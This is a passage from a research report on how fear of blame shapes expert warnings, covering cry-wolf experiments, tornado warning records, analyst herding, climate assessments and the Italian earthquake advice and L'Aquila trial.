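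In an earlier version of the game, students followed bare advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it. The advice was worth taking, because salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 17%, and roads froze after about 40% of the aid's warnings. Explaining this arithmetic to another group did not help. Early errors in that version also reduced students' trust in later forecasts. Students gave a run of fairly accurate forecasts a trust rating of 2.86 out of 5 if they saw it first, but 2.36 if they had already seen a run with twice the error.

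Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a similar advantage for probabilities in a game that paid real money. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students chose whether to pay a fee to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. The loss had a 50% chance on average, so without a forecast, students did best to pay if their fee was 25 tokens and to take the risk if it was 75. Recommendations alone were better at keeping students to this default, but probabilities were better at persuading them to depart from it when they should. Bolton and Katok blame the cry-wolf effect, which was stronger for recommendations because they sounded certain. Giving both captured most of the benefit of each. As in the road-salting game, explaining how the researchers had worked out the recommendation did little to make up for leaving out the probability.

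Acting on a warning of a rare disaster means departing from normal behaviour, so this result favours giving probabilities. But a low probability can also discourage people from taking worthwhile precautions. In the earlier road-salting game, when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. This is a serious drawback for an adviser whose warning is justified at a 10% or 1% chance of disaster, and another reason to state both the probability and the recommended action.

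### Saying "unlikely" or "20%"

Researchers in this area have studied misses less than false alarms, but psychologists have examined one kind of miss that is close to false reassurance. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark had 291 people read about a volcano and an expert's estimate of how far the lava would flow. Depending on the group, the expert called a flow of 3.5 km "unlikely", gave it a "20% likelihood", or used both phrases, in either order. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km, and rated the expert again.

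Every expert lost credibility, but the one who said "unlikely" lost the most and the one who said "20% likelihood" lost the least. Adding the number in brackets after the word did not help much, although participants thought the forecast less wrong when the number came first. In a second experiment, with 243 people and stories about a flood and a forest fire, a range of 10–30% protected the expert as well as a single figure did. In a third, with 246 people, there was no significant difference between wide ranges, narrow ranges and single figures.

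Jenkins and colleagues think "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so people feel misled when it does. In earlier research, people completing a sentence about what was "unlikely" often chose an outcome that had never occurred in the data they were shown. An expert who says "unlikely" to mean a one-in-five chance may therefore leave the public thinking there is no chance at all.

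The wording affected what participants thought of the expert but had no detectable effect on what they said they would do. After the surprise, participants in the first experiment leaned further towards evacuation, whichever expert they had read. Those in the other two were willing to pay more for home insurance, and the wording made no consistent difference. Many explained their evacuation decisions with some version of "better safe than sorry", which is easy to say when they would not bear the burden of evacuating a city.

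Using numbers does not seem to protect an adviser after a false alarm. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, also tested the case in which a "likely" event does not happen, and found that the wording made no difference. So the advantage of numbers applies to advisers who played down a danger that then arrived.

Words can also have an advantage over numbers. In two later experiments, with 258 and 601 people, a financial adviser either said that a share was unlikely to rise much or gave the chance as 20% or 25%. Participants thought better of the adviser who had given a number when the share did rise, but better of the one who had said "unlikely" when it did not. In the larger experiment, these differences were 0.80 and 0.46 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary between people) respectively.

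As a rough estimate, suppose these gaps apply to every forecast of 25%. Three times in four the event does not happen, which gives the word an average gain of 0.75 × 0.46 = 0.35. One time in four it happens, for an average loss of 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. The gain is larger, so an adviser who cares about their average rating should say "unlikely". This is a plausible reason why experts keep using vague words even though, as Jenkins and colleagues note, audiences generally prefer numbers. The calculation leaves out how much more a town will resent an expert for missing a fatal earthquake than a reader will resent one for missing a rise in a share price.

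### Answering for results or for method

The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) defines accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves. Their audience must be well informed and care about accuracy and sound reasoning, and its views must be unknown to them. People tend to move towards their audience's views when they know them, and to defend what they have said once they have committed themselves.

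Tetlock repeated the point about conformity in an interview with Beck (2017), saying that accountability almost always changes decisions but "it's not always good". Experts who advise on a public controversy seldom meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. They usually know what ministers and critics think, and they have often published their own views.

Many psychologists have recommended judging people by their method rather than their results, because fear of a bad result can make people think less flexibly and stick with failing plans. Most of the supporting experiments lasted a single session and used tasks with known answers. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017) ran a longer test with more than a thousand volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence. From August 2014 to June 2015, the volunteers gave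 probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither.

The researchers expected that judging people by method would help at first, because guidelines protect beginners from common mistakes. They expected judging by results to help more in the long run, because it leaves people free to experiment. Over the ten months, forecasters who answered for results did become more accurate than those who answered for method, but those who answered for method wrote explanations that were more useful to other people.

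"Results" in this experiment meant something very different from the verdict of a newspaper or a court. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and states q can expect a score of

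p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when q = p. Honesty is therefore the best policy, whereas under the blame described in the last section, an adviser might do better by shading the truth. The finding is good evidence for scoring forecasters on many questions. It says very little for blaming them after one bad outcome.

The incentive to report honestly is weak for rare events. If a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% says so, their expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If they say 0%, it is 0.10. For a forecaster who believes the risk is 1%, the expected scores for saying 1% and saying 0% are 0.0099 and 0.0100. It would take a very large number of questions to distinguish the two by score, and an adviser under pressure to seem calm could say 0% with almost no effect on their expected score.

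There is little other evidence on whether it works better to judge people by their results or by their method. Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments and found no overall difference. Judging by results worked better on complex tasks (by 0.48 standard deviations), and judging by method worked better on simple ones (by 0.96). These estimates are doubtful because results varied widely between experiments, even within each type of task. The paper also gives a total of 1,080 participants, but the group sizes it lists add up to 1,362, apparently because it repeats the tournament's figures for an unrelated experiment.

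*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability generally failed to improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. Many of the risks that governments ask experts about, including those from AI, are politically charged and very hard to predict. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) describes two opposite dangers in changing conditions, "mindless conformity" and "reckless deviation". An advisory body that fears blame for breaking procedure is more likely to conform mindlessly.

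### How far the laboratory is from a disaster

Most participants were students or people who take online surveys for a small fee. The students in the road-salting study averaged about 19 years old. Jenkins and colleagues' participants were unusually good with numbers, and in the third experiment the less numerate ones lowered their view of the expert's credibility more. The benefit of giving numbers may therefore be smaller among the general public.

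The stakes were also low. Bolton and Katok's students earned about $17 each, and nobody in any of the experiments lost a home or a relative. It is unclear which way this biases the results. People might study a warning more carefully if their lives depended on it, or be far angrier when it proved wrong. Records of tornado warnings are better evidence on this point because the stakes were real.

The cry-wolf games also let students learn from experience whether the advice was any good. They saw the result of each decision at once, over 60 or 100 rounds, and the harmful event happened about 30% of the time in one game and 50% in the other. Rare disasters don't allow this kind of practice, since a town may get only one serious earthquake warning in a generation. Jenkins and colleagues' stories are closer to a single disaster, but participants only imagined it, and the outcome was always the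 one the expert had thought less probable.

The advisers were mostly computers or fictional characters, so these experiments provide more evidence about how audiences assign blame than about how experts respond to it. The agents in *Why Blame?* were real people who saw what the principals paid them, but the study was designed to explain the payments, not the agents' later choices. Chang and colleagues' forecasters were accountable for their own judgements, but they gave probabilities and did not have to decide when to warn anyone, so the tournament could not show whether accountability changes the threshold for warning.

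## Forecast records and surveys of experts

Unlike the volunteers in Chang and colleagues' tournament, forecasters at the US National Weather Service must decide whether to warn the public whenever a storm looks capable of producing a tornado. About three in four of their tornado warnings are false alarms. The agency tracks this share, called the false-alarm ratio, along with the share of tornadoes they warned about and how many minutes' notice they gave.

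### Whether tornado false alarms cost lives

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found evidence that false alarms increase tornado deaths and injuries. The study compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for factors such as tornado strength and the length of advance warning. It estimated 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries in areas where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. The cry-wolf effect would explain this, but casualty records do not show how people responded to warnings.

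Two later surveys asked people what they had done. For one, reported in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) completed 804 telephone interviews between 2008 and 2010, each within about a month of a local tornado or tornado warning. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action, especially sheltering. The estimated odds of acting were about 18% lower where the ratio was ten percentage points higher.

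The respondents did not seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. These impressions did not predict whether respondents acted. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result. One reason for caution is that counties with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect whether people shelter.

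*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed about 4,000 people online in the south-eastern states in 2016 and found no significant link between a county's false-alarm ratio and whether people said they had acted on a warning. On average, participants thought about 39% of local warnings were false, while the true figure for their counties was about 87%. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. Participants mostly associated false alarms with relief and gratitude. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, although 38% said they would second-guess it.

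The two surveys may disagree because the places Lim and colleagues studied offered little contrast between good and bad warning records. About 30% of their participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. The average county had also received only 12 or 13 warnings, so a single tornado could change its false alarm ratio by about eight percentage points. Trainor and colleagues had more contrast because they sampled the whole country, but states such as Minnesota and Mississippi differ in many ways besides their false alarm ratios.

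The surveys also had different weaknesses. Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent event, which people remember better, but only 11% of the households they tried took part. They called landlines, and 31% of respondents were over 65. Lim and colleagues had a larger and younger sample but asked about past tornadoes, however long ago they had happened. What people say they would do after a false alarm is also weak evidence, since most people like to think they would be sensible.

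The casualty figures and the national survey suggest that the cry-wolf effect is real but probably weaker than many forecasters assume. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the National Weather Service. An agency that warns less to protect its credibility may therefore lose some credibility when it misses a tornado.

### Forecasters who began to warn less

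On 22 May 2011 a tornado killed 159 people in Joplin, Missouri, although forecasters had issued a warning for the city 17 minutes before it touched down. According to the National Weather Service's *NWS Central Region Service Assessment Joplin, Missouri, Tornado* (2011), most of the residents interviewed waited for confirmation of the danger before they sheltered, such as seeing the tornado or hearing the sirens a second time. The assessment concluded that frequent use of the sirens had made people complacent.

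The sirens were a poor guide to the agency's record because local officials also sounded them for severe winds without a tornado. The assessment nevertheless recommended reducing people's perception of false alarms while keeping the existing detection rate. Clearer messages could partly achieve this. But reducing the number of false alarms usually means missing more tornadoes, as the agency had argued in 2005 when it explained why it was not meeting its false-alarm target. It said emergency managers would tolerate more false alarms in return for longer notice and better detection.

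*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) examines how the warnings performed over time. The table gives the percentage of tornadoes in each category for selected years.

| Year | Warning issued before the tornado | Warning issued during the tornado | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26.2 | 7.7 | 66.1 |
| 2011 | 70.1 | 8.5 | 21.4 |
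| 2012 | 62.5 | 11.6 | 26.0 |
| 2014 | 46.9 | 11.7 | 41.3 |
| 2016 | 50.2 | 13.9 | 35.8 |

After 25 years of improvement, the detection rate fell sharply in 2012 and kept falling for two more years. When forecasters did warn in advance, their average notice also fell, from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012–2016.

Forecasters missed more tornadoes, but their false-alarm ratio also fell, which would not have happened if they had simply become less skilled. Using signal detection theory, Brooks and Correia found that skill (the d′ measure that Tetlock and Mellers discuss) had stayed about the same while the warning threshold had risen. Tetlock and Mellers suspected the same kind of shift in American intelligence but could not measure it.

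Brooks and Correia also checked other explanations. The years after 2011 had fewer large tornado outbreaks, and tornadoes are harder to predict outside outbreaks, but that should have raised the false-alarm ratio. Changes in the strength of tornadoes explained less than a tenth of the fall in detection. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which had not come under the same pressure over false alarms, were the most useful comparison, and their performance barely changed in 2012.

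This comes close to the test described at the start of the report, since the advice changed after the criticism and similar advice that was not criticized did not. But Brooks and Correia say only that the change is "consistent with" a response to calls for fewer false alarms. At about the same time, forecasters began issuing shorter warnings, typically 30 minutes instead of 45, which also lowered the detection rate. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, a review for the US Commerce Department's inspector general, could not determine the cause of the decline but cited Brooks and Correia's explanation as a possibility.

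At first sight the forecasters got very little for the tornadoes they missed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that the false-alarm ratio fell only from 73% to 70% between 2011 and 2015, while the official detection rate fell from 75% to 58%. But the ratio hides how many fewer warnings there were. Suppose each successful warning catches one tornado:

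- In 2011, 100 tornadoes meant 75 successful warnings. These were 27% of all warnings, so there were about 278 warnings and 203 false alarms.
- In 2015, 100 tornadoes meant 58 successful warnings. These were 30% of all warnings, so there were about 193 warnings and 135 false alarms.

Forecasters therefore avoided about 68 false alarms but missed 17 more tornadoes, a ratio of four to one. The figures are rough, because one warning can cover several tornadoes and the official detection rate gives partial credit for a late warning. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated that harm. The agency's forecasters raised their warning threshold without calculating where it should be.

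The harm was probably smaller than the number of misses suggests, because most of the additional misses were weak tornadoes. A Minnesota emergency manager told The Christian Science Monitor that these were mostly "hitting cornfields and forests." Bewley and colleagues found that the agency still met its target for notice of the most damaging tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and shorter notice have about equal effects on casualties, and concluded that reducing one by increasing the other would not save lives.

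None of this shows that the forecasters feared blame. Harold Brooks told The Christian Science Monitor that the Joplin findings were a key reason for the new attention to false alarms. James Spann, a television forecaster in Alabama, where tornadoes killed 252 people on one day in April 2011, said there was "no doubt in my mind" that false alarms had led to deaths that year. A forecaster who believed this had a good reason to warn less, even without fearing blame. Official targets may have mattered too. In the 12 years after 2011, the agency met its false-alarm target nine times and kept missing its targets for detection and notice. Bewley and colleagues' review covers years in which those targets already existed, so it cannot show whether they caused the change.

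### Stock analysts who lose their jobs

Researchers can compare stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings with both the actual earnings and the analysts' later careers. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts (those far from the consensus), even when the forecasts were equally accurate.

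The second finding matters more here. An employer who punishes inaccuracy may just be removing bad forecasters, but punishing boldness among equally accurate analysts gives young analysts a reason to keep quiet when they disagree with the consensus. Hong and colleagues also found that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often, as one would expect of people waiting to see what others thought.

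These patterns fit the herding theories described earlier, but a beginner who knows less than other analysts also has an honest reason to move towards their view. The study documents both the penalty and the behaviour but does not show that one caused the other. Employers may also have seen something in bold newcomers, such as carelessness, that the accuracy figures did not capture.

Clement and Tse (2005) found that analysts were more likely to be bold if they were experienced, had been accurate before or worked for a large brokerage. Bold forecasts were also more accurate than those that followed the herd. Investors therefore probably lose useful information when less established analysts conform. Analysts would not necessarily become more accurate by being bolder, since they may make bold forecasts only when they have good information.

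Employers can also reward errors in a particular direction. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate forecasters were more likely to move to prestigious brokerages, but that optimists did better than others who were equally accurate. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when analysts covered shares that their employer was helping to sell. Optimism also mattered more during the stock market boom. These analysts had a reason to be optimistic that was unrelated to blame for earlier mistakes, so it is hard to infer fear of blame from a pattern of reassuring forecasts.

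### Understatement in climate assessments

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate Change Prediction* that climate scientists, whom critics have often accused of alarmism, had more often understated climate change than exaggerated it. They called this "erring on the side of least drama". Their main examples came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

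The clearest case is sea level, which satellites showed rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the best estimate in the IPCC's 2001 projections was less than 2. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than expected. Its September extent fell by about 7.8% a decade between 1953 and 2006, compared with an average of about 2.5% in the climate models used for the IPCC's 2007 report.

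The cause of these errors is harder to establish. Brysse and colleagues pointed to scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and dispassion, which make a dramatic finding seem less credible than a dull one. Accusations of alarmism could add to that pressure, but the norms would produce understatement even without such accusations. The IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18–59 centimetres by the end of the century has another explanation. It left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists could not yet model them well, as the report stated. Leaving out a danger that is hard to calculate lowers the estimate even when nobody intends to calm the public.

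The pattern does not extend to every climate forecast. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature with later measurements. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did once the researchers adjusted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. The IPCC has overstated dangers too. Its 2007 assessment wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and almost all the model runs in its 2013 report showed more warming for 1998–2012 than thermometers recorded.

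Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that overprediction happened, but thought it less common. To test that properly, someone would need to list all the projections before checking how they turned out, because both sides can find striking examples. Sea level and sea ice are good evidence that assessments have sometimes understated danger, but they only weakly support the idea that fear of being called alarmist was the reason.

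### What officials and scientists report about themselves

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about their motives, though the answers depend on honesty and self-knowledge. For *C.Y.A.* (2019), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer surveyed about 950 managers in public administration about "defensive" decisions, in which a manager passes over the option they think best for the organisation and chooses one that will protect them if something goes wrong. The managers classed about a quarter of their most important decisions as defensive.

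That is a large share for something people have reason to hide. But the managers were describing administrative decisions, not forecasts, so the survey does not show whether an expert would change a probability for the same reason. The survey is better evidence about the officials who receive expert advice. An official who wants protection may ask for a warning that justifies caution or for reassurance that justifies doing nothing, depending on which error would bring more blame.

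The COVID-19 pandemic exposed many scientists to public hostility for the first time. In October 2021 the journal *Nature* published a survey of 321 scientists who had spoken about the disease in the media or on social media. More than two-thirds reported bad experiences as a result, 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and 15% had received death threats. The scientists attacked most often were the most likely to say that the experience had greatly affected their willingness to speak to the media again.

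*Nature* distributed the survey partly through organisations that put scientists in touch with journalists, so there was no fixed list of invitees and no meaningful response rate. Scientists who had suffered abuse had more reason to fill it in. Those whom abuse had driven out of public life may have been less likely to hear about it, which would bias the results the other way.

In 2022, the journal *Science* surveyed a known list of 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19 and received 510 replies, a response rate of about 5%. Of those who replied, 38% (about 194 people) reported at least one kind of attack, from insults to death threats. If no one who ignored the survey had been attacked, the true share would be only about 2%. The true share is presumably between 2% and 38%, but the survey data are not enough to narrow that range.

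Both surveys counted abuse that followed speaking in public, but did not record whether it followed a missed prediction. Scientists attacked for defending vaccines had usually not made a forecast that failed. At most, the surveys suggest that hostility makes some experts less willing to speak, and they rely on what experts said they would do, not on a count of interviews they later refused.

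## Earthquake advice in Italy, 1985 to 2015

Italian earthquake advisers raised a false alarm in 1985 and gave false reassurance in 2009, and officials raised another false alarm in 2013. People blamed those responsible each time, and the head of the agency involved in 2013 attributed that year's false alarm to the punishment for 2009. The sequence resembles the cycle that Tetlock and Mellers suspected in American intelligence. It is easier to examine because courts and newspapers preserved much of what people said, and several of the same people took part in both 1985 and 2009. There is some evidence that blame drove the swings, but it is weaker than the sequence suggests.

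### The Garfagnana alert of 1985

On the morning of 23 January 1985, an earthquake of magnitude 4.2 shook the Garfagnana, a hilly part of northern Tuscany. Seismologists at the National Institute of Geophysics checked what had followed similar shocks. They then informed the civil protection ministry and the Major Risks Commission, a panel of scientists that advises on disasters. At about eight that evening, a television newsreader announced that a dangerous shock was possible within 48 hours and named ten towns.

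L'Unità's *Pesante sconfitta del governo cade il decreto Craxi-Pannella* (1985), a front page that led with a vote in parliament, describes that night. Thousands of people drove off through rain and fog, blocking the mountain roads, and the telephone lines failed under the number of calls. Calvino Gasparini, the institute's vice-president, told the paper that nobody could be certain of another shock but that past statistics made one "probable". No dangerous shock came. Later research put the chance of a violent earthquake after such a shock at about 2%, so "probable" was a poor description of the danger.

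Blitz Quotidiano (2013), an Italian news site, reported 28 years after the event that the civil protection minister, Giuseppe Zamberletti, had evacuated 100,000 people. L'Unità described on its front page an announcement that put the towns on alert and closed the schools.

Within two days Luigi Persico, a magistrate in Modena, opened an inquiry into whether the alert amounted to the crime of *procurato allarme*, or raising a false alarm. According to l'Unità's *Terremoto probabile* (1985), Persico was more interested in whether officials had done everything possible to prevent panic than in whether they should have announced the danger. Modena's prefect, the government's representative in the province, had received the alert at 7.20 pm and was still discussing how to tell people when the television news reported it. The mayors also found out from television, when their town halls were closed.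 One said that with a few minutes' notice he could have opened the building and given people somewhere to turn.

Critics accused Zamberletti of raising a false alarm and also attacked Enzo Boschi, who led the institute, but the alert did not end either man's career. Zamberletti was still minister a year later. According to l'Unità's *Trenta miliardi per la prima costruzione di zona 'pre-terremoto'* (1986), he was promising about 30 billion lire to strengthen public buildings in the area. Engineers had by then surveyed every building in Castelnuovo, the area's main town.

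### What people in L'Aquila heard

Tremors began near L'Aquila, the capital of the Abruzzo region, in October 2008, and there were more than 100 in March 2009 alone. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a physics laboratory, claimed that radon readings from detectors he had built himself showed that a large earthquake was coming. At least two of his predictions were false alarms, and one led people to flee Sulmona, a town about 50 kilometres away. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the authorities placed Giuliani under investigation for *procurato allarme* (raising a false alarm) eight days before the earthquake.

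On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks. One of about magnitude 4 struck that afternoon. Guido Bertolaso, who ran the national Civil Protection Department, telephoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible for civil protection, to say that nobody should make such claims. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes the rest of the call from the trial documents. Bertolaso said he would bring the country's best seismologists to L'Aquila as a "media move", "because we want to reassure and calm people". He told Stati they would say that a hundred small tremors were better than silence because they released energy.

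Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, gave a television interview on 31 March, shortly before the scientists met. *Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk* (Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori, 2019) prints a transcript. He said that people in Abruzzo had to live with earthquakes and should stay attentive without being anxious. He also said there was no danger, and that scientists kept telling him the situation was favourable because of the "continuous discharge of energy". The interviewer suggested a glass of local wine in the meantime, and De Bernardinis agreed. The interview aired after the meeting, and nobody told viewers it had been recorded beforehand.

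The scientists were more guarded. Four members of the Commission attended the hour-long meeting, along with other experts and officials. According to the minutes, Boschi said that a large earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could absolutely rule it out. Giulio Selvaggi, the director of the national earthquake centre, said that smaller shocks had come days or weeks before some recent earthquakes, but that many sequences of small shocks had not led to a large earthquake. Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, concluded that there was no reason to treat a series of small shocks as a precursor of a strong one. He added that L'Aquila would have a big earthquake sooner or later and that the only defence was stronger buildings and better planning.

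Nobody gave a probability. Stati thanked the scientists for statements that would allow her to reassure the public. Barberi, Stati, De Bernardinis and the mayor then held a press conference, but according to Imperiale and Vanclay, broadcasters used the earlier interview instead.

At 3.32 am on 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people.

### How unlikely the earthquake was

A few months later, Giuseppe Grandori and Elisa Guagenti, two retired professors from the Politecnico di Milano, estimated in *Prevedere i terremoti* (2009) that the chance of a strong earthquake soon after a shock like the one on 30 March was about 2%. This was more than 100 times the risk in an ordinary week. They based the figure on three other Italian areas and southern California, and assumed that it also held for L'Aquila. The appeal court later quoted expert evidence that only 0.1–0.3% of Italian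 earthquake sequences in the previous 30 years had preceded an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more. The two estimates do not necessarily conflict, since the first is for single shocks of about magnitude 4 and the second is for whole sequences, many of them weaker.

By either estimate, a strong earthquake was unlikely as of 31 March. An authority that evacuated L'Aquila's roughly 70,000 inhabitants at every 2% risk would do so about 50 times for each strong earthquake, and at 0.1–0.3% it would do so about 330 to 1,000 times. If a strong earthquake would kill 300 people and an evacuation would save them all, each evacuation would save an average of six lives at a 2% risk and less than one at the lower estimates. Di Bucci and colleagues reasonably ask how long such an evacuation should last and who would answer for the losses if no earthquake came.

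But the authorities could have taken less disruptive precautions. Grandori and Guagenti argued that calmly explaining the temporary rise in risk would have caused little further alarm, because people were already frightened. The authorities could also have chosen assembly points, prepared to evacuate hospitals and advised people to leave damaged houses. Some families already went outside after a tremor. This habit had saved lives in the Garfagnana in 1920, when many people slept outdoors after a shock and a violent earthquake struck the next day.

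The low probability was therefore a good reason not to evacuate L'Aquila, but it did not justify telling people that there was no danger. The claim about energy release was worse because it implied that the tremors had made the city safer. If Grandori and Guagenti are right, the tremors had raised a very small risk about a hundredfold.

Bertolaso organised the 2009 meeting and gave Giuliani's predictions and the regional office's blunder as his reasons for it. The embarrassment of 1985 may also have contributed to the reassurance, because Barberi, Boschi and Zamberletti all knew what a false alarm was like. Barberi had chaired the Commission in 1985 and Boschi had led the institute. Zamberletti was the Commission's president in 2009, but he was absent from the meeting.

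The scientists also had scientific reasons to be less alarmed than in 1985. Grandori and Guagenti describe widespread disappointment with short-term earthquake prediction. According to expert evidence at the appeal, 23 seismic sequences affected Abruzzo in the twentieth century, eight of them near L'Aquila, without leading to a strong earthquake. Anybody who learned from those cases would have warned less often than the advisers of 1985, even without a fear of blame. The investigation of Giuliani is better evidence that the law discouraged warnings in 2009, but he was an outsider whose methods the Commission's scientists rejected anyway.

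### The convictions and the appeals

In June 2010 prosecutors charged seven men who had attended the meeting: De Bernardinis, Barberi, Boschi, Selvaggi, Gian Michele Calvi, Claudio Eva and Mauro Dolce. On 22 October 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted them all of manslaughter. He sentenced each to six years in prison and a permanent ban from public office, both suspended until the appeals were over, and awarded victims' families about €8 million in compensation, payable immediately.

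Scotti explains in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* that Billi convicted the seven because he thought they had assessed the risk carelessly and given the public incomplete and ambiguous information. Many scientists thought the court had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake, but Billi accepted that nobody could have predicted it. He reasoned that if science cannot predict earthquakes, it cannot predict their absence either, so the defendants had no basis for sounding certain.

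Billi also had to link the reassurance to particular deaths. Relatives testified about how each victim had behaved during earlier tremors, whether the victim had heard the meeting's conclusions, and what the victim did afterwards. Billi held the defendants responsible for the deaths of 29 people who would normally have left home after a small shock but stayed indoors that night. He excluded, for example, an elderly woman who used to sleep near her door during tremors, because her roof collapsed too quickly for this to have saved her.

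On 10 November 2014, the appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. It agreed that official reassurance had kept some victims indoors, but attributed this only to his interview. The judges found that the meeting had not been a formal session of the Commission and that the scientists had been advising the Department, which alone was responsible for what the public heard. They also thought Billi should have judged the experts by the science of the time. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in November 2015.

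According to Di Bucci and colleagues, the appeal judges believed that only since L'Aquila had scientists taken seriously the idea that small earthquakes can trigger larger ones. That is questionable, because Grandori and Guagenti, writing in 2009, cited several earlier studies that treated foreshocks as a real but unreliable precursor, including their own research on the Garfagnana. The Supreme Court prosecutor called the experts' message "neutral" because they had said that the chance of a major earthquake had neither risen nor fallen. If the risk had risen a hundredfold, that message was too reassuring. Still, the case for acquitting the scientists did not depend on this point alone, since it was De Bernardinis who told viewers that there was no danger.

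Di Bucci and colleagues attribute the first verdict to common errors of judgement, such as seeing the earthquake as predictable once it had happened. They argue that scientists took the blame for the failures of politicians, who had never decided how much earthquake risk the region should accept or done enough about its weak buildings. They also reject the central distinction in Billi's ruling, arguing that asking scientists to assess the specific risk at that moment is the same as asking them for a prediction. Dolce, one of the acquitted scientists, is a co-author.

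Imperiale and Vanclay are much harsher on the scientists. They call the meeting a "political stunt" and note that Barberi and Dolce each phoned Bertolaso afterwards to say it had gone as instructed. The experts discussed the chance of an earthquake but largely ignored the condition of the buildings, although everyone involved had known for about 20 years that many were unsafe. Imperiale and Vanclay believe the scientists escaped conviction only because Italian law did not define how to assess risk.

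Di Bucci and colleagues go too far in equating a risk assessment with a prediction. An adviser can say that a risk has risen to 2% without predicting anything. But the trial was exposed to outcome bias. On the estimates above, there was at least a 98% chance that no strong earthquake would follow the meeting. If none had, the interview would have been just as misleading, but it is hard to imagine anybody prosecuting seven people for it. Imperiale and Vanclay's evidence about the telephone calls is stronger grounds for criticism because it does not depend on the outcome. It suggests a lack of independence, which is different from causing deaths.

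### Resignations and a narrower role

The Commission's members resigned in protest at the 2012 verdict. They suspended their resignation the following week, according to PreventionWeb's *Italian scientists suspend resignation over quake ruling*. Luciano Maiani, the president, credited an encouraging signal from the prime minister's office, and the environment minister had said on television that he hoped the appeal would succeed. The Commission was also dealing with an earthquake emergency in the Pollino area of southern Italy. The threshold model predicts that advisers may fall silent when the blame for any error becomes too great, but this silence was brief and was as much a protest as a way to avoid blame.

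The verdict may have had a more lasting effect on how seismologists saw their job. In April 2013 Stefano Gresta, president of the national institute (by then called the National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology), acknowledged in the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* that the convictions had had a big impact. He said scientists were now more aware that their role "must be exclusively limited to our results and interpretations". The institute's work had already contributed to another alarm.

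### The Garfagnana alarm of 2013

A new series of shocks began in the Garfagnana on 25 January 2013 with a magnitude 4.8 shock. A magnitude 3.3 shock followed in the early hours of 31 January. That morning the institute told the Civil Protection Department in a note that a new fault might have become active and could cause more shocks. According to the local news site barganews, Gresta told reporters that the institute had sent such notes twice a day since the series began and that this one contained no forecast.

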